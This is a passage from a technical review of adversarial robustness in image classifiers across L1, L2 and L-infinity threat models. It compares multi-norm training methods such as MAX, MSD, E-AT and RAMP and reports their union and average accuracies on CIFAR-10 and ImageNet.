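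The filters also hide the gradient, so the loss changes in steps along the directions that matter for L1 and L2. For two test images, Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss along the perturbation found by PGD and along one found by a gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack succeeded in a direction at right angles to the one PGD explored.

Under the definition used here, a thresholded pixel is a robust feature for L-infinity because it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation. But a network can use this feature without having learned anything new about digits. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image would have a similar effect, and Tramèr and Boneh note that this works well against L-infinity attacks on MNIST.

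The trick depends on the norm, since only L-infinity limits each pixel this tightly. It also requires images with an empty range of brightness between background and stroke. CIFAR-10 photographs have pixels at every brightness, so many would fall close to any threshold.

Oddly, the L-infinity-trained network has a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained against those attacks. Training against L1 or L2 PGD could therefore have achieved a lower loss by learning the same thresholds as the L-infinity-trained network. Instead, it reached a solution that has a higher loss under PGD but holds up much better against stronger attacks. What a network learns therefore depends on the norm and partly on where the optimisation happens to stop.

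### Sparser gradients after L-infinity training

If adversarial training penalises the dual norm of the gradient, L-infinity training should produce gradients with a small L1 norm, and probably sparse ones. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work out how this happens for a single-layer network. After an L-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon$, one training step on an example $(x, y)$ changes the weight on input $i$ in proportion to

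$$y x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

The average of $y x_i$ is the input's strength, or how far it leans toward the label. A positive weight therefore tends to shrink when its input's strength is below the budget, the same condition as in the example with 101 coordinates. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of inputs that are independent of the other inputs given the label.

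They also tested convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of clothing. For each prediction, they computed an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed. One of their two methods, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. The maps were significantly sparser, as measured by the Gini index, after L-infinity training than after ordinary training, and with a suitable perturbation budget the networks lost little or no clean accuracy.

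Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the weights. For logistic regression, the penalty made the attribution maps almost as sparse as adversarial training did. For the convolutional networks, the penalty produced much less sparse maps than adversarial training at the same clean accuracy. They infer that sparse attributions in a deep network need not come from sparse weights.

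MNIST is an awkward test of this, however, because thresholds also produce zero gradients at background pixels. Some of the sparsity on MNIST could therefore come from the same thresholding that makes the network robust. Fashion-MNIST may have the same problem, since its images also have plain dark backgrounds.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with two layers. They consider what happens as the training set and the network grow without limit while the budget shrinks toward zero. Many classifiers may then be equally accurate on clean data, and they prove that training converges to one of these that minimises

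$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_q \,\mu(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

Here $f$ is the function the network computes, $\mu$ is the density of the data and L_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. The second term measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. For a linear classifier under L-infinity, the two terms are $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$.

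The paper's two-dimensional example partly explains how the norm affects the features a network learns. Part of the plane contains no information about which side belongs to which class. Ordinary training produced a very winding boundary there, while L-infinity training produced one made mostly of straight pieces parallel to the axes. Along each of these pieces, the network ignores one of the two inputs instead of just responding less to both.

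The theorem is limited to two-layer networks and to a close relative of adversarial training that matches it exactly only for certain losses. It also requires $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\epsilon\sqrt{n})$ to approach zero, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The theorem gives no threshold for how small this quantity must be, but it is about 5 for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a budget of 8/255, which is clearly far from the limit.

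Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser by the Hoyer measure. The Hoyer result matters more because that measure ignores scale, whereas a network could lower the L1 norm just by shrinking its whole gradient. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the gradient map was noisy after ordinary training and visibly sparse after L-infinity training.

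Both studies compare L-infinity training only with ordinary training, so they don't show whether other kinds of adversarial training would have the same effect. According to the theory, they wouldn't. L2 training should favor gradients with a small L2 norm without specifically pushing entries to zero, while L1 training should limit the largest entry and so spread the gradient more evenly across its entries.

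The norm ratios from Garaev and colleagues indirectly measure how concentrated a network's gradient is, because an L2 perturbation is about as concentrated as the gradient. Under L2 PGD, the lowest and highest ratios for the L-infinity-trained network were both about half those for the L2-trained one. The attack fooled the two networks on similar shares of images, so the ranges are reasonably comparable. This is probably the best evidence so far that L-infinity training concentrates the gradient more than L2 training does, although it comes only from the images with the lowest and highest ratios.

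### Gradients that resemble objects

The gradients of robust networks also tend to look more like the object in the picture, as Tsipras and colleagues observed. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a simple model of L2 training. Two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variances, and the learner estimates the mean and variance of each input. The resulting classifier gives input $i$ a weight of $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, so it relies heavily on inputs that vary little.

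Under L2 adversarial training with a small budget, the learned mean stays correct, but the learned variance of each input becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. Take two inputs with equal means of 1 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives the second input 100 times the weight of the first. With $\lambda = 10$, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the second input gets only 8.7 times the weight. The classifier has become less sensitive to a small but informative change.

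Its gradient also turns toward the line joining the two class means, and the angle between them falls from about 44 to 38 degrees in this example. If the difference between two class means looks like an object, the gradient should look more like that object after training. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior on the features, one that favours directions suited to the L2 norm. Their analysis covers only L2, but the formula shows why the norm should matter. L2 treats all directions in pixel space alike, and the added variance is the same in every direction when the original variance is zero. L-infinity singles out the pixel axes, so sparse gradients and object-like gradients may be separate effects that occur together in L-infinity-trained networks.

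### Reusing a robust network's features

Another way to test whether training changes a network's features is to reuse them on a different task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) took networks trained against L-infinity attacks on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10, either by retraining all the weights or by freezing the network and training only a new linear classifier on its features. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

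| L-infinity budget on ImageNet | ResNet-18, frozen | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.0 | 78.2 | 97.1 |
| 0.5/255 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 97.7 |
| 2/255 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| 4/255 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 97.9 |
| 8/255 | 89.2 | 93.7 | 98.0 |

Adversarial training improved the ResNet-50 by up to 15.5 points when its features were frozen and only a new linear classifier was trained on them. The robust network's features must therefore contain different information, or at least arrange it more usefully. A uniformly weaker response to the same patterns would not easily explain the gain, because the new classifier can rescale the features to compensate.

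Most of the gain comes at a budget of 0.5/255, half a brightness step, and retraining all the weights nearly removes the difference. The results cover only L-infinity training, so they are evidence that the features change, but they don't show whether the change is specific to that norm.

Garaev and colleagues measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images and the decision boundary by averaging the L2 norm of the perturbations that the DeepFool attack needed. For a ResNet-50, the average was 0.17 after ordinary training, 1.37 after L2 training and 1.18 after L-infinity training. L-infinity training therefore moved the boundary away almost as far as L2 training did, even measured in L2. For the smaller ResNet-18, the average after L-infinity training was only 0.10, less than after ordinary training. Garaev and colleagues take this as a sign that L-infinity training brings images closer to the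 boundary, but they also point out that the same network withstood many PGD attacks, which makes the measurement doubtful.

### Features, errors and overlapping directions

There are at least three accounts of what a perturbation exploits, and they lead to different expectations about norms.

On the first account, from Ilyas and colleagues, perturbations add real but fragile features of the data. Its main support is the wrong-label experiment. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the perturbed images with shifted labels, and the architectures that learned the most were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is what one would expect if different networks find the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that such features are more than overfitting, and suggests that people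 can't recognise them because human perception or cognition is limited. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images tested, so the patterns may not be completely foreign to people.

This account predicts that the norm used to make the perturbations affects which attacks the trained network resists. In Tramèr and Boneh's task with one strong feature and many weak ones, an L1 attack toward a random class changes the strong feature. A network trained on the relabelled results would learn to use that feature and so resist L-infinity attacks. A network trained on relabelled L-infinity perturbations would learn the weak features, which resist L1 attacks. If photographs contain both kinds of feature, repeating the wrong-label experiment with L1 and with L-infinity perturbations should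 produce one network that resists L-infinity attacks and another that resists L1 attacks. The rebuilt datasets from Garaev and colleagues showed no such contrast between L2 and L-infinity, which is mild evidence against the prediction, but comparing L1 with L-infinity would be a much stronger test.

The second account treats perturbations as errors in the network's function that have no basis in the data. Preetum Nakkiran defended it in "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", another of the 2019 *Distill* replies. As Ilyas and colleagues report, he built adversarial perturbations that don't transfer between networks, and a network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. They accept the result and say that their own experiments never ruled out such errors. The two results are compatible, since they show that some perturbations carry useful features and others don't. Neither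 settles the more important question of how common each kind is under an ordinary attack.

If most adversarial perturbations exploit errors in the network, the norm determines only which errors an attacker can reach. Training against one norm would fix the errors inside that norm's ball and leave those outside it, so poor robustness under another norm would not require a conflict between features. Training on both norms should then recover most of the lost robustness. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results fit this fairly well, since training on both attacks closed most of the gap. This account explains less well why gradients become sparser under L-infinity training in particular, unless the dual norm changes the gradient without changing which features the network uses.

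*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so stores them along overlapping directions. Reading out one feature then picks up a little of many others. An attacker could exploit this by slightly changing many unrelated features until their combined interference looks like a feature that isn't there.

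The norm used in training could affect how much a network's features overlap. Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features and every pair overlaps by 0.05, about what random directions in 400 dimensions would give. If the attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, an L-infinity limit, the reading of one feature can change by $\epsilon(1 + 999 \times 0.05) \approx 51\epsilon$. With an L2 limit of $\epsilon$ on all the changes together, it can change by at most about $1.9\epsilon$. With an L1 limit, the most it can change is $\epsilon$, the same as with no overlap, because the attacker does best by changing the feature itself. L-infinity training should therefore reduce overlap the most, and L1 training should reduce it little or not at all. Real attackers change pixels, and each feature depends on many pixels, so a network may not follow this pattern closely. Researchers could test this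 by comparing the overlap in networks trained against different norms.

The overlap explanation also has to account for the wrong-label experiment. If the interference depended on how one network happened to arrange its features, another network could not learn anything about real images from it, yet the second network classified 43.7% of them correctly. Overlap could still explain this result if the data lead different networks to overlap the same features. But then the perturbation would again reflect a pattern in the data, making this explanation hard to distinguish from the first.

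## Training against several norms at once

If a model fails under a norm because it never trained against it, the obvious fix is to train against several norms at once. This works fairly well on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained only against L-infinity attacks classifies 6 to 8% of test images correctly under all of the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Several training methods raise this to 40 to 45%, though L-infinity accuracy falls by a few points. The methods differ more in training time than in robustness.

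### Union accuracy and average accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under all of several threat models. Average accuracy is the mean of its robust accuracies under the individual threat models. Tramèr and Boneh define both measures as error rates and consider the union more natural for security, since an attacker who can choose the norm needs only one attack to succeed.

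Average accuracy across norms can hide an almost complete failure against one of them. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks. It kept 48.1% accuracy under L-infinity, 59.8% under L2 and 7.7% under L1. Its average accuracy was 38.5%, but its union accuracy was 7.7%.

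Union accuracy depends on both the accuracy against each attack and how much the failures overlap. If a model withstands each of three attacks on 60 images out of 100, its average accuracy is 60%, but its union accuracy could be anything from 0 to 60%. In practice the failures overlap a lot. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 and L-infinity attacks has an average accuracy of 64.1% and a union accuracy of 61.1%, so it resists both attacks on about 61% of the images, exactly one on 6%, and neither on 33%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the type of perturbation.

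Papers use these terms differently. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, calls an average over two norms "union". An average is never lower than the true union accuracy and can be much higher, so the two shouldn't be ranked together.

### The training methods and their cost

Training for union accuracy replaces the attacker's problem in adversarial training with a maximum over norms as well as perturbations:

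$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method runs one attack per norm on every image and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, so it minimises the worst loss across the norms. Their AVG method runs the same attacks but trains on all the perturbations, which minimises the average loss. With three norms, both methods take about three times as long as training against one, and MAX discards two thirds of the perturbations it computes, which seems wasteful when their losses are nearly equal.

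Maini and colleagues merged the three attacks into one, called multi steepest descent, or MSD. At each step it

1. computes the gradient at the current perturbation
2. takes a trial step for each norm and projects the result onto that norm's ball
3. measures the loss at the three trial points and continues from the highest.

MSD's trial steps are the usual ones for each norm, except that the L1 step changes several values. MSD uses the same gradient for all three trial steps, so it takes about twice as long as training against one norm, rather than three times as long.

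The relative step sizes affect which norm MSD favours. For a linear loss, a step of size $\alpha$ raises the loss by $\alpha$ times the dual norm of the gradient. With the gradient $(4, 2, -2, 1)$ from earlier, the dual norms are 9 for L-infinity, 5 for L2 and 4 for L1. Step sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 would raise the loss by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.08, so MSD would take the L2 step. Doubling the L1 step size would make it take the L1 step instead. Maini and colleagues found that adjusting the step sizes could correct MSD's bias toward one norm but didn't help MAX or AVG.

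If every attack found the worst perturbation in its own ball, MAX would solve the attacker's problem exactly. The argument for MSD therefore depends on the attacks being imperfect. MSD can take L-infinity steps and then switch to L1 steps, which may lead to a perturbation that neither attack would find alone.

A cheaper option is to use only one norm per batch. Stochastic adversarial training, or SAT, which Croce and Hein credit to Madaan and colleagues, picks L1, L2 or L-infinity at random. It costs the same as training against one norm. Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), also uses one norm per batch but leaves out L2 altogether. For full training, they report that simply alternating between L1 and L-infinity works well. For short fine-tuning, they choose the norm with probability

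$$P(p) = \frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\},$$

where $e_p$ is the model's recent error rate on training images attacked under L_p. Their L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 has test errors of 92.3% under L1 and 51.9% under L-infinity. If its training errors were the same, fine-tuning would start with about 64% of batches under L1, and the share would fall as the model improved.

Short fine-tuning on a new norm can quickly destroy the robustness a model already has. Croce and Hein took a very large L-infinity-trained network and trained it for three epochs on L1 attacks alone. Its L1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its L-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, designed a method to limit this loss. For each batch, RAMP

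1. attacks every image under both L-infinity and L1
2. selects the images that the model still classifies correctly under L-infinity
3. on those images, penalises any difference between the class probabilities under the two attacks
4. adds the ordinary loss on whichever of the two perturbations is worse for each image.

The total loss is $L_{\max} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the loss from step 4 and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty from step 3. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is meant to pull the model's predictions under L1 toward predictions that are already correct under L-infinity.

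When RAMP trains a network from scratch, it also uses clean images. Each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares the weight changes layer by layer. If the two changes in a layer point in broadly the same direction, RAMP adds part of the clean update to the attacked one, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. Otherwise, it discards the clean update for that layer. The clean training adds about 6 seconds per epoch for a ResNet-18, compared with 78 seconds for ordinary adversarial training. Jiang and Singh report that RAMP's total training time is between those of E-AT and MAX.

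### Why L1 and L-infinity may be enough

E-AT leaves out L2 because a linear classifier that withstands both L1 and L-infinity attacks must also withstand fairly large L2 attacks. The L1 and L-infinity balls don't themselves contain all of these L2 perturbations. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the smallest perturbation outside both balls has an L2 norm of only

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.22.$$

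The smallest L2 perturbation outside both the L-infinity and L1 balls changes one value by just over 8/255, which takes it out of the L-infinity ball, and every other value by about 1/255, which together take it out of the L1 ball. Its L2 norm is 0.22, so training on the two balls covers every L2 perturbation up to that size, less than half the usual budget of 0.5.

A linear classifier does much better because its score at a weighted average of two perturbed images is the same weighted average of their scores. If it classifies both images correctly, it also classifies every weighted average of them correctly. A linear classifier that is robust in both balls is therefore robust throughout their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in the balls.

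The size of the largest L2 ball in the hull follows from the dual norms. Let the classifier have weights $w$ and a margin $m$ on some image. It withstands the L1 attack if $\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty < m$ and the L-infinity attack if $\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1 < m$. For any vector, $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, since each squared weight is at most its absolute value times the largest one. Combining these gives

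$$\|w\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}},$$

so the classifier withstands any L2 perturbation up to $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$. This is above the usual L2 budget. (Croce and Hein give an exact formula and print its value as 0.6178, but the formula yields 0.614.) The bound is tightest for a classifier with equal weights on about 382 values and zero weight on the rest.

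For a neural network, this is only a rule of thumb. Networks with the common ReLU activation are linear within each of many small regions, but the linear function changes from region to region, and the hull around an image can cover many regions. A network can therefore classify two perturbed images correctly but misclassify an image between them.

Croce and Hein tested the rule by fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with different pairs of budgets. They kept the product $\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty$ fixed, so the L2 robustness predicted from the hull stayed the same, while the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The models' L2 robustness hardly changed, as predicted. However, some of the similarity could be because all the models started from the same network, which was already fairly robust under L2, and trained for only three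 more epochs.

Jiang and Singh's experiments with other budgets only partly match the geometry. When they raised the L2 budget to 1.5, well beyond the guaranteed radius of 0.61, a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT kept only 25.5% accuracy under L2, compared with 35.7% for MAX, which trains on L2 attacks. Leaving out L2 clearly hurts accuracy there, as the geometry suggests it might. When they instead cut the L-infinity budget to 2/255, the guaranteed L2 radius fell to 0.31, below the L2 budget of 0.5, but E-AT still kept 64.1% accuracy under L2, compared with 63.6% for MAX. The hull gives a radius within which a linear classifier is safe, and a network may well be safe beyond it.

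Jiang and Singh use a different rule to choose the pair of norms for RAMP: they take the two balls with the largest volumes, which they state are L1 and L-infinity at the usual budgets. But in 3,072 dimensions, the standard formulas give an L1 ball of radius 12 a smaller volume than either an L2 ball of radius 0.5 or an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, so the rule would select L2 and L-infinity. The convex hull is a better reason for choosing L1 and L-infinity.

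### Early results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models on both L1 and L-infinity attacks and measured union accuracy, the share of test images a model classifies correctly under both attacks. Training on the stronger attack for each image (MAX) gave 61.1%, and training on both attacks for each image (AVG) gave 59.4%. With no trade-off between the two norms, 66.2% would have been possible.

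Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST models trained on all three norms had a union accuracy of only about 50%, well below the accuracy of any single-norm model against the attack it was trained on. These models also learned first-layer thresholds that mask the gradient, so they looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks.

Maini and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment at the same budgets and obtained union accuracies of 42.1% with MAX, 34.9% with AVG and 58.4% with MSD. The MSD model had fewer threshold filters. MAX was unreliable even after a wide search over training settings, with only 10% of the settings giving a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Nearly all the models from every method scored above 50% against gradient-based attacks alone, so an evaluation using only those attacks would have hidden most of the difference.

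MSD initially outperformed MAX on CIFAR-10, but a later comparison found that they performed about the same. With budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for L-infinity, L2 and L1, Maini and colleagues reported union accuracies of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. Two years later, Croce and Hein trained the same type of network with all three methods at almost the same budgets and measured 43.9% for MSD, 40.1% for AVG and 44.0% for MAX.

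The evaluations differ, so a change in any one figure is weak evidence, but a 12-point lead over MAX had disappeared. The most likely explanation is a stronger L1 attack during training, since the L1 PGD attack that Maini and colleagues used gave little L1 robustness even when they trained on it alone. MAX relies on each attack being strong on its own, so it would gain the most from a better one.

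### Full training at the usual budgets

The next table compares ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. All figures are percentages. The RAMP rows come from Jiang and Singh, and the others from Croce and Hein. Jiang and Singh used the full AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein used only its two gradient-based PGD attacks, which they had found accurate enough for adversarially trained models.

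| Training | Union | Average | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 6.3 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 84.0 |
| L2 only | 20.9 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 88.9 |
| L1 only | 22.1 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| SAT | 40.4 | 54.2 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 83.9 |
| AVG | 40.1 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 84.6 |
| MAX | 44.0 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 80.4 |
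| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 81.9 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 82.1 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 44.6 | 53.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 81.2 |

Every multi-norm method at least nearly doubles the union accuracy of the best single-norm model. The differences among these methods are much smaller, and their ranking depends on the measure. SAT and E-AT have the highest average accuracy but lower union accuracy than MAX, MSD and RAMP.

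Robustness to L-infinity attacks largely determines the union accuracy. The MAX model withstands L-infinity attacks on 45.7% of images and all three attacks on 44.0%, so only 1.7% of images survive L-infinity but fail under L1 or L2. SAT and AVG have lower union accuracy even though they are more robust under L1 and L2, because the extra robustness there adds almost nothing to the union. The trade-off is largest under L1, where the MAX model loses 10.9 points compared with the single-norm model. It loses 2.7 points under L2 and 2.4 under L-infinity.

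If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to another, union accuracy could reach 48.1%, the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained model under L-infinity attack. MAX falls 4.1 points short. The gap was 5.1 points in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, which used smaller perturbation budgets and no L2 attack.

RAMP's advantage over MAX in union accuracy is doubtful when models are trained from scratch. RAMP's highest figure is 44.6% (standard deviation 0.6 points across runs), compared with 44.0% for MAX (standard deviation 0.7). With $\lambda = 2$, the setting that Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments, the two methods have the same union accuracy. At that setting, RAMP has 1.7 points more clean accuracy and needs less computation for training, which may be the better argument for it.

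### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

Fine-tuning a trained model for three epochs can work nearly as well as training from scratch. Croce and Hein took the ResNet-18 with a union accuracy of 7.7% and fine-tuned it with each method. The table gives each method's mean results over five runs, in percent, and its time per epoch.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
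|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

E-AT reaches 42.2% in about eight minutes of training, but loses 3.8 points of accuracy under L-infinity attacks and one point of clean accuracy. It never trains on L2 attacks, yet its L2 accuracy is within half a point of the best. It matches MAX's accuracy on the union in a third of the training time.

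Three epochs of fine-tuning raised L1 accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7% while keeping most of the L-infinity accuracy. This would probably have taken longer if resistance to L1 attacks required an entirely different set of features. An L-infinity-trained network may already contain many of the features it needs and only have to reweight them. But some kind of robust training has to come first, since Croce and Hein found that fine-tuning a normally trained model gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy.

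The starting norm has only a modest effect on final union accuracy. An L2-trained network of the largest type went from 32.4% to 49.7% union accuracy, and an L-infinity-trained network of the same type went from 8.1% to 51.2%. For a given network type, starting with L-infinity training gave the best results on CIFAR-10, presumably because L-infinity is the hardest of the three norms there.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so it can be used on networks that would take a great deal of compute to train from scratch against several norms. Jiang and Singh applied E-AT and RAMP to five larger L-infinity-trained networks and evaluated them on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The starting L-infinity accuracies come from Croce and Hein's tests on 1,000 images. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of wide convolutional networks.

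| Starting network | Extra training images | L-infinity at the start | Union after E-AT | Union after RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 50.9 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | No | 56.6 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| WRN-28-10, from Carmon and colleagues | Yes | 59.1 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| WRN-28-10, from Gowal and colleagues | Yes | 62.9 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| WRN-70-16 | Yes | 65.6 | 51.6 | 53.3 |

RAMP beats E-AT on every network, by 1.7 to 4.8 points, so its advantage is more convincing here than in training from scratch. Jiang and Singh write that the advantage grows with model size, but the table doesn't show this, since RAMP leads by 1.7 points on both the smallest and the largest network.

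These networks lose more accuracy under L-infinity. The WRN-70-16 starts with 65.6% L-infinity accuracy, and separately trained versions reach 81.7% under L2 and 70.2% under L1. A single model with no trade-off could therefore reach 65.6% on the union, but the best result is 12 points lower.

The gap between multi-norm models and specialists is wider for the WRN-70-16, which trained with 500,000 extra images, than for the ResNet-18, which trained with none. This comparison doesn't settle whether a shortage of data causes the gap, because the fine-tuning was short. Croce and Hein report that union accuracy keeps rising with more epochs, and a large network may need more of them than a small one. Full multi-norm training of a large network on the extra data would be a much better test.

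### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have changed the record less than their headline figures suggest, partly because many of those figures use different datasets or budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23%, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The 2025 study of bandit optimisation includes semantic attacks as well as L_p attacks, so its set of perturbations is different. Public rankings don't help much either. Scionis and colleagues rank models under each norm separately, which isn't enough to calculate union accuracy.

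In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) penalized correlations between a network's weights, which they estimated from the activations in its last layer. They added this penalty to RAMP on a ResNet-18 and compared the result with RAMP alone. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with the L-infinity budget cut to 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with the usual L-infinity budget and the L2 budget raised to 1.5. Nearly all the difference between the 59.9% and the 44.6% in the table above comes from the smaller L-infinity budget, which is a quarter of the usual one. Jin and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, and the gains are about the size of the run-to-run variation that Jiang and Singh reported at the usual budgets. The combination may be slightly better than RAMP alone, but the evidence is weak.

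*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison at the usual budgets. It compares three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates: SGD, the usual choice for adversarial training; AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately; and Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix nearly orthogonal, so that no direction in the matrix changes much more than the others. Yan, Huang and colleagues trained five networks for 100 epochs, using either L1 or L-infinity attacks on each batch. The table shows union accuracy for the best weights saved during training, with accuracy for the final weights in brackets.

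| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 (35.1) | 36.5 (32.4) | 39.3 (37.8) |
| WRN-34-10 | 37.7 (31.4) | 37.2 (35.0) | 37.9 (37.1) |
| WRN-34-20 | 36.5 (33.3) | 34.7 (34.6) | 39.2 (11.1) |
| ViT-B | 29.6 (24.8) | 12.0 (13.5) | 27.0 (19.2) |
| ViT-L | 32.5 (26.6) | 11.2 (10.6) | 28.2 (21.6) |

None of these results beats the 42.4% that Croce and Hein obtained with E-AT on a ResNet-18. The best of them uses SGD on the smallest network. Yan and colleagues also tried SAM, which perturbs the weights during training to find flatter regions of the loss. It reached 40.6% on WRN-34-10, nearly three points more than Muon, but each update needs two gradient computations.

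The most useful finding may be how much results depend on when training stops. With SGD, the ResNet-18 lost 5.3 points between its best and final weights, more than the spread between AVG and RAMP in the earlier table. With Muon, the WRN-34-20's union accuracy fell from 39.2% to 11.1%, because its L1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1% while its L-infinity accuracy fell by only two points. Yan and colleagues chose the best weights by L-infinity robustness on a small validation set, which is usually a good guide to union accuracy but would miss a drop like this. Reported differences between multi-norm methods can therefore easily come from their stopping rules.

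Yan and colleagues state that single-norm training still specialises to its own threat. This is clear for the ResNet-18 but much less so for the transformers, a difference they don't emphasise. With SGD, L-infinity training alone gave the ResNet-18 a union accuracy of 8.1%, compared with 40.4% for training on both norms. The two figures are 28.1% and 29.6% for ViT-B, and 30.3% and 32.5% for ViT-L. ViT-B had 32.6% accuracy under L1 attacks without training on them.

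Eilers and colleagues found that attacks near $p = 1$ had to change a high share of the pixels to fool ViT models, even when the models had no adversarial training, so these networks may depend less on isolated pixels. They are also much less robust overall than the convolutional networks, which leaves less for L1 training to add. The effect doesn't seem to hold for transformers in general, since two L-infinity-trained transformers that Croce and Hein tested on ImageNet kept only about 3% accuracy under L1 attacks.

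### ImageNet and certified bounds

Croce and Hein fine-tuned ImageNet models with E-AT for one epoch, producing what they believe were the first multi-norm results on that dataset. Their budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1. For these L-infinity and L1 budgets, the hull argument gives an L2 radius of $\sqrt{255 \times 4/255} = 2$, which equals the L2 budget. Fine-tuning raised union accuracy from 0.0% to 21.7% for an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 and from 2.7% to 26.7% for an XCiT-S transformer. The ResNet-50's L-infinity accuracy fell from 29.8% to 27.3%, and its clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.0%.

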